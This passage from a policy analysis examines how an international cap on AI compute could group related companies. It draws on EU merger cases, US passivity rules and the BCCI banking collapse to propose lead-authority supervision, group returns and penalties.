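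These decisions are hard to reconcile with EDF/CGN if state ownership is what matters, but they fit a test of who makes a company's decisions. But in all three cases, the Commission also reached the answer that gave it the power to review the deal. Even if all three answers were right, this makes them weaker precedents for a compute regulator, which would gain power only by grouping companies together.

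### What the test means for different countries

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom all rent out AI computing power and belong to central SASAC. If each held 90,000 H100-equivalents, then under the reasoning in EDF/CGN they would probably count as one group with 270,000, and would have to give up 170,000 to meet a limit of 100,000. Alibaba and Tencent would each keep a full allowance, because SASAC does not own them. It would be unclear how to count the many data centres owned by Chinese cities, because the Commission did not settle how to treat city-owned companies.

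A cap should not copy the Commission's grouping by industry. If owning refineries puts a chemical company in the energy industry, owning a few thousand chips could put a state bank in the AI industry. It would be simpler to include every state company with more than 5,000 H100-equivalents, the disclosure threshold suggested earlier, and then ask whether it makes its own decisions about compute.

Whether to count state-owned companies together also depends on the purpose of the cap. An export limit like the 75,000-chip limit on Chinese buyers is meant to restrict a country, so counting its state-owned companies together serves that purpose, though a national ceiling would do so more directly. In a treaty, the same rule would give a country with ten private developers ten allowances and a country with ten state-owned developers perhaps only one, so China would have little reason to sign.

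In the Gulf, ownership is more concentrated and the same people often run several companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, has chaired both MGX and G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Shared leadership is one of the signs of coordination in the EU test, so a regulator would probably count the two together. Whether to combine companies matters less in Saudi Arabia for now, because the sovereign fund has put most of its AI business into one company, Humain. OpenAI and Anthropic would not be counted with either country's companies as long as the Gulf funds hold only small stakes in them.

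The result would be different for France. The state owns all of EDF, but only about a quarter of the defence company Thales and slightly less of the telecom company Orange. With a 50% ownership threshold, only EDF would be in the state's group. With a 10% threshold, all three would be, and their chips would be counted together with any at national laboratories. Under the approach the Commission took to EDF and Areva, even a majority-owned French company would have a good case for its own allowance.

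Separate allowances would still let a government tell ten supposedly independent companies to train one model. The clause on pooled training covers that case.

### Ways to narrow the rule

#### Exemptions for passive investors

US merger law lets an investor buy up to 10% of a company's voting shares without notifying the government if it buys them "solely for the purpose of investment", meaning it does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. The FTC has long regarded certain conduct as inconsistent with this purpose, such as nominating a director, asking other shareholders for their votes, or competing with the company. Amazon and Google sell models that compete with Anthropic's, so they would have trouble qualifying for an investor exemption with the same conditions under a compute cap.

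The exemption relies on the investor's own account of its intentions. In 2014 and 2015 the investment firm ValueAct bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two rival oil-service companies that planned to merge, and claimed to be passive. The Justice Department alleged that ValueAct had intended from the start to influence the merger, and the firm paid $11 million in 2016 to settle. ValueAct was a shared investor in two competitors, much like the fund that owns parts of A and G. The government needed ValueAct's internal documents to show what it intended.

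#### Passivity commitments

US bank regulators ask for more than a statement of intention. An investor that acquires 10% of a bank's voting shares normally has to seek approval, and large index-fund managers can pass that level just because their funds grow. Regulators have let them do so in return for passivity commitments, which are written promises not to seek board seats, try to influence the bank's management or policies, or use the threat of selling shares as pressure.

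For years the regulators largely trusted the managers to keep these promises. Jonathan McKernan, then a director of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, argued that this was not enough. Around the start of 2025, the FDIC reached new agreements with Vanguard and BlackRock that made it better able to check their conduct.

For a compute cap, the promises should concern compute and models. An investor with 10% or more of a developer could avoid further review by promising the following:

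- It will not appoint directors or staff.
- It will not try to influence what the developer trains or how many chips it buys.
- It will not receive unreleased models, model weights or training plans.
- It will not make its money depend on any of these things.

The fund that owns parts of A and G could easily sign this. Amazon and Google might also be able to sign it, because it does not forbid them from renting chips to Anthropic at market prices. The bank version would be harder for them to sign because it usually restricts business between the investor and the bank.

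#### Information barriers and certified independence

An information barrier stops two parts of an organisation from sharing information, for example by giving them separate staff, offices and computer systems. Since 1998, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has let parts of a financial group report their shareholdings separately if they invest and vote independently behind such barriers. A cap could use the same approach for a fund manager whose separate teams hold stakes in A and G.

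Barriers between two companies are less convincing when their shared owner can dismiss both chief executives, because that owner can coordinate the companies even if they exchange no documents. In EDF/CGN, the Commission held that confidentiality rules and separate boards did not stop SASAC from influencing CGN's strategy through its other powers.

Certifying independence addresses that weakness if the owner signs too. Under the futures rules, a senior officer can already certify that two businesses trade separately. Under a cap, A, G and their shared investor would each certify that nobody directs both companies' compute. For state companies, the ministry or agency that holds the shares would have to sign, and the companies should add evidence of independent behaviour, such as competing bids for the same chips or customers. If a certificate proved false, the regulator would count the companies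 together from the date it was signed.

### A broad rule or a narrow one

The best argument for a broad rule with exemptions is that it gives companies a reason to disclose their ties. A company that the regulator has wrongly grouped with others will apply for an exemption and hand over its contracts, while one that the regulator has wrongly left out will say nothing. The regulator also doesn't have to discover each link itself, which matters when investors' agreements are private.

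Supporters of aggregation can argue that shared investors may weaken competition even without giving orders. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that overlapping shareholders had raised US airline fares by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares, not their owners. Even if the first study is right, higher fares are weak evidence about compute, because airlines can compete less without instructions from shareholders, while A and G would have to coordinate deliberately to train a model together.

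The case for a narrow rule is that a broad one would mostly group companies that should be counted separately. A 10% threshold would group four of the six pairs in the table, and a regulator would probably have to exempt all four, since none of the investors is known to decide what the developer trains. Until then, their investors' chips would put the developers over the cap. If the rule's main cases all ended in exemptions, it would in effect only require disclosure, which the law can do without grouping companies.

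The narrow rule is therefore better for private investors, and the 50% threshold and the presumptions of control for smaller stakes already provide one. The regulator would still get most of the information that a broad rule produces by requiring every investor that discloses a 10% stake to also sign the passivity commitments or submit its contracts. The same requirement should apply to an investor with 5% or more of each of two competing developers, which would cover Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

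The regulator should count companies with the same majority state owner together until they show that they make their own decisions. The companies should have to prove this because the evidence is in government files that an inspector, especially a foreign one, may never see. CGN had to use its articles of association and China's laws to argue that it was independent, and the Commission could test that argument only because the relevant laws were public.

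## Reporting and enforcement when a group spans several countries

Private groups can be just as hard for a foreign inspector to examine. Suppose a treaty caps every company at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and company A has three subsidiaries, A1, A2 and A3, in three member countries, each with chips equal to the cap. Each country's authority counts only the chips on its own territory and reports no breach, so A can run 300,000 without lying to anyone. The authority in A1's country may know that A owns A1 and may even find A2 in a foreign ownership register, but the register doesn't list chips, and the authority cannot order a company abroad to disclose them.

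### BCCI, the bank with no supervisor for the whole

Bank supervisors learned about this problem from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, and the other was in the Cayman Islands, according to Hong Kong's *Report by the Commissioner of Banking to HE the Governor*. BCCI ran most of its global business from London.

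*The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI, explains that each of the three governments had a reason to leave the bank's supervision to someone else. Luxembourg did not regulate BCCI because the bank did no banking business there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank, and so the responsibility of the other two. BCCI also had one auditor for Luxembourg and another for the Cayman Islands, so no auditor saw the whole group either.

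Supervisors later tried to oversee BCCI as a whole. BCCI appointed a single auditor towards the end of 1987, and officials from Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain began meeting in May 1988, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. They shared information, but this made none of them responsible for the whole group. When the auditor reported evidence of fraud in early 1990, the Bank of England looked for ways to keep BCCI open. It withheld information that the Federal Reserve had asked for, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. It also encouraged BCCI to move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi, whose government and royal family were the majority shareholders. Abu Dhabi then kept the records from British and American investigators.

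The Bank of England had tentatively agreed to let BCCI reorganise as three separate banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, but regulators closed it on 5 July 1991, when it had about $20 billion of assets on paper, according to MEED's *Big bills still to be paid*. About a million small depositors lost their deposits. An official inquiry by Lord Justice Bingham found that the Bank of England had relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the lead (Hansard, 1992).

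The bank BCCI was a criminal fraud, and better-structured supervision might have done no more than expose it sooner. A corporate group can exceed a compute cap with its combined compute in three countries without committing any fraud, so the need for a single supervisor is greater than it was for BCCI.

### What the 1992 standards would mean for a cap

The Basel Committee published principles for supervising banks' foreign offices in 1975 and revised them in 1983, but they were only recommendations. After BCCI collapsed, the committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) restated some of them as four standards that its members expected one another to observe. Each standard has a close equivalent under a compute cap.

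| Standard for banks | Equivalent under a cap |
|---|---|
| A capable home authority supervises the whole group. | One lead authority adds up the group's chips in every country. |
| The home and host authorities must both consent to a new foreign office. | The lead and host authorities must both approve a large new site, or more chips at an existing one. |
| The home authority can gather information from the group's offices abroad. | The lead authority can inspect sites abroad, and every host receives the group's report. |
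| A host can restrict or refuse an office if the other standards are not met. | A host can refuse new chips or limit the use of those already there. |

The first standard requires the home authority to collect reports and check that the figures are reliable, through its own inspections or other means. The authority must also be able to stop a group from adopting a structure that hinders supervision. *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, a checklist published in Hong Kong, adds the legal power to share information with host authorities. A host country could apply the same tests to a lead authority before accepting that authority's totals.

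Under the standards, if neither authority objects to the usual division of work, both are considered to have accepted it. A cap should include the same rule so that neither authority can later claim that the group was another authority's responsibility.

*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. A report by the Basle Committee (1996) and a group of offshore supervisors made 29 recommendations for overcoming problems in applying them. A treaty on compute should therefore require each member to put the lead authority's powers into national law. Otherwise, A2 could refuse a foreign inspector, and its own government would have no legal power to make it cooperate.

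Hosts may also be reluctant to use their right to refuse, because they gain investment from data centres while the cap mostly benefits other countries. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore was assessing a US rule that could end the region's data centre boom. The lead authority therefore needs the power to order A to reduce its fleet in a country whose government would rather keep it.

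### Choosing the lead authority

The authority in the country where A has its headquarters is the obvious one to lead. US chip rules already depend on where a company is headquartered, though they use this to decide who needs a licence, not to add up a group's chips.

Since November 2023, sellers of advanced AI chips have needed a licence under the same headquarters test that the remote-access rule now applies to rented compute. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. After the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, sellers were unsure whether the requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. A seller therefore needs the same licence to supply a Chinese developer's subsidiary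 in Malaysia as to supply the developer itself. The Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated 17 June, added that the guidance covers computers and other products that contain the chips.

Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The guidance still means a lot of work for sellers. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises them to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate.

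The headquarters test can also cover companies that few people would call foreign. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) give the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would count as Chinese because China's Geely owns most of it.

A cap should copy the May guidance's step of tracing a subsidiary up to its ultimate parent, but with two changes. First, a cap has to count the chips that companies already have. The guidance lets "bona fide operators" of data centres, a term it doesn't define, keep using theirs until further notice. An export rule can do this because it controls shipments. Second, a cap should define "headquartered", which the guidance doesn't. If the term meant the place of registration, BCCI's lead supervisor would have been Luxembourg, where BCCI did no banking. The lead authority for a cap should be in the country where A's senior staff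 decide what the chips run, because the people and records that an inspector needs are there.

### Companies that move their headquarters

Manus, a company that makes AI agents, shows how quickly a group can move between countries. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta acquired Manus on 29 December 2025. Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds in the spring of 2026, even though Manus was by then based in Singapore and owned by an American company.

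In June, Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, as part of a plan for its early investors to buy it back (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). By September it was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

The dispute was about who could own Manus, not about chips. But if the lead authority for a compute cap had been the one in the country where the group had its headquarters, responsibility for Manus would have passed from China to Singapore, then to the United States, and then away from the United States, in little more than a year. Each new authority would have had to learn the group's structure from scratch. China might also have claimed to be the lead throughout.

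A move does not change A's total, because every chip counts wherever A is based. A gains only if the new lead authority is weaker or loses track of the group. The treaty can limit both risks:

1. The old authority stays in charge until the new one confirms in writing that it has the full file and accepts responsibility.
2. The old authority keeps copies of all records and can still demand documents about the period before the move.
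3. If two countries both claim the lead, or neither does, the one with the most of the group's chips leads until the treaty's governing body decides.

The second rule is a response to BCCI's move to Abu Dhabi, after which investigators lost access to both the documents and the witnesses.

### The group return

The lead authority needs one report covering the whole group. A's top company should file it every six months and report any change of more than 5,000 H100-equivalents within ten days. The AI Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly reports would have covered much of the same information, and "national" validated users would also have had to list their current customers, as Patel and colleagues explain.

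| Part of the return | What A enters | How an authority can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Group chart | Every company in which A has 10% or more, with votes, profits, directors and loans secured on its shares | Share registers, loan agreements and other groups' returns |
| Chips by site | Address, chip models, serial numbers, owner and operator | Visits, sellers' records and electricity use |
| Leases | Compute that A rents from others, with dates, renewal options and guarantees | The providers' returns |
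| Large customers | Each customer renting 500 H100-equivalents or more from A, with its ultimate parent | The customers' returns and usage records |
| Changes since the last return | Purchases, sales, transfers, new companies and moves of headquarters | Customs forms and the previous return |

The last row lets an official check the others with arithmetic. Suppose A's last return listed 90,000 chips, and A has since bought 15,000 and sold 5,000. The new return must list 100,000. If it lists 92,000, A has to explain where 8,000 chips went. Transfers inside the group should cancel out. If A1 reports sending 10,000 chips to A2 and A2 reports receiving 6,000, the official knows which shipment to investigate.

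All sites must count their chips over the same dates. The return should give the group's highest seven-day average and the count at each site during those seven days. If each country chose its own week, A could move chips from one country to the next and leave them out of every count. Inspectors in different countries should sometimes visit A's sites on the same day, so that A can't move chips between visits.

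The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China is a precedent for the customer list. Under that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for a list of remote users, but only those who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A cap would need a list that covers customers from every country.

Hosts need the group chart and the national totals to see whether A is over the cap. They don't all need A's customer names and site addresses, and a host might pass those details to its own AI developers. Each host could receive full details for sites on its territory and ask the lead authority for details of other sites when it has a specific reason.

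### Who has to prove what

In 1981 a group of Middle Eastern investors asked the Federal Reserve for permission to buy an American bank holding company, Financial General Bankshares. The Federal Reserve had substantial circumstantial evidence that BCCI was behind them, but it approved the purchase because the investors and their well-known lawyers said that BCCI was neither financing nor directing it, which was untrue. The Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation only in January 1991, after a New York prosecutor told it that BCCI had made very large loans secured on the shares.

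The Federal Reserve accepted assurances about a fact that loan documents could have settled. Under a cap, A should have to prove with records that its return is complete, since A can get documents from its own subsidiaries far more easily than a foreign official can. If an authority suspects that A has left out a company, it should first have to produce some evidence of a link, such as a payment for chips or a job run by A's staff. A would then have to show that the company is independent. Otherwise, an authority could make A prove that it is independent of any company in the world.

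If A says that a host country's secrecy law forbids it to hand over the records, which may be true, the lead authority should assume the site holds as many chips as its power supply could run, because A chose to put chips there. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a site with a 70-megawatt contract would count as 50,000 H100-equivalents until A proved that it held fewer.

### Penalties that reach a parent abroad

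In 1991, three weeks after BCCI closed, the Federal Reserve began an enforcement proceeding against BCCI Holdings, the parent company in Luxembourg, and its foreign banks. It fined BCCI $200 million for breaking ownership laws at three American banks, according to the International Compliance Association's *The BCCI Scandal*. Prosecutors indicted BCCI's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, but Pakistan refused to hand him over, and he died there in 1995 without facing trial.

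A $200 million fine would not deter A. At $2 per H100 per hour, the use of A's 200,000 excess chips is worth $9.6 million a day, so the fine equals about three weeks of use. A host country can collect a larger fine from A's subsidiary there if the law makes every company in the group liable for the whole amount.

The chips are a better target, because they are inside some country's borders even if A's directors are not. A host country can order the operator to switch them off and can stop new ones from arriving. But the hosts need to coordinate, because if all three ordered A to remove the excess, A might have to shut down everything, and if each waited for the others, A would remove nothing. The lead authority should therefore decide where to make the cuts. If it fails to do so within 30 days, each host could order the same proportional cut, which would reduce each of A's three sites from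 100,000 chips to about 33,000.

Members that make or export chips can also stop supplying the whole group. Under the US remote-access rule of November 2026, foreign companies involved in evasion risk temporary export bans and a place on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will also consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion. The United States can make these threats credibly because its rules cover most advanced chips. A treaty should require members to act together, so that one powerful country cannot use the cap as an excuse for a trade dispute.

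### Parents outside the treaty

If A's parent is in a country that has not joined, no member can make it file a return, and its own government may refuse to help.

The 1992 standards let a host admit a bank whose home authority is inadequate if the host supervises the local offices on a "stand-alone" basis. That can work for a bank, because the host can require the local office to hold enough capital of its own. Under a compute cap, stand-alone supervision would recreate the original problem, with three hosts each supervising 100,000 chips. Instead, the member country with the most of A's chips should become the lead authority and add up everything the group holds in member countries.

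Chips held outside the treaty's member countries are harder to deal with. Suppose A has 150,000 chips in its home country, which is not a member, and wants another 60,000 in member countries. If the treaty counts only chips on members' territory, A can have all 60,000, for a total of 210,000, and every developer has a reason to move its parent company and most of its chips outside. If the treaty counts chips worldwide, A is already over the cap, so members must refuse all 60,000.

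Worldwide counting is the better rule, and A should have to prove how much compute it has at home before any member approves a site. If A refuses, members should treat its allowance as fully used. These rules cannot force A to reduce its compute at home, and they may push some data centres into non-member countries. Those problems matter less if the members include the main chip-making countries, which can refuse to sell A more chips. Without those countries, the treaty could do little more than keep A out of its members' territory.

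### When countries define affiliates differently

Definitions of a group can vary even within one government. In the US, the Affiliates Rule, suspended in trade talks with China, uses a threshold of 50% ownership, while proposed rules on farmland would require data centre projects to report foreign interests of 10%, according to the National Law Review. Similar differences between countries could leave some companies counted in no group.

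Suppose A and B own a company, H, which holds 100,000 chips. A has 40% of the votes and 90% of the profits, and B has the rest. A's country and B's country both use a 50% ownership threshold, but A's country applies it only to votes and B's country applies it only to profits. H therefore belongs to neither group and gets a full allowance of its own, even though both countries apply their thresholds correctly. If the two countries swapped definitions, H's chips would count in full toward both A and B.

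The treaty should prevent this with one minimum definition that all members must use, covering votes, profits, rights to assets and control by other means. It should also say which authority decides disputed cases and require the others to accept that decision when they calculate treaty totals. For H, the lead authorities for A and B would have to decide jointly, and H's chips would count toward both companies until they did.

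Some countries will want a stricter test, such as a 25% ownership threshold, and the treaty can let them apply it to chips on their own territory. If A has 70,000 chips and owns 30% of another company with 60,000, a country with a 25% threshold would count the two as one group with 130,000 chips and could refuse to let either company expand there. A would still comply with the treaty if it had no other control over the second company. Each country can work out its own total from the same return, because the return lists every stake of 10% or more.
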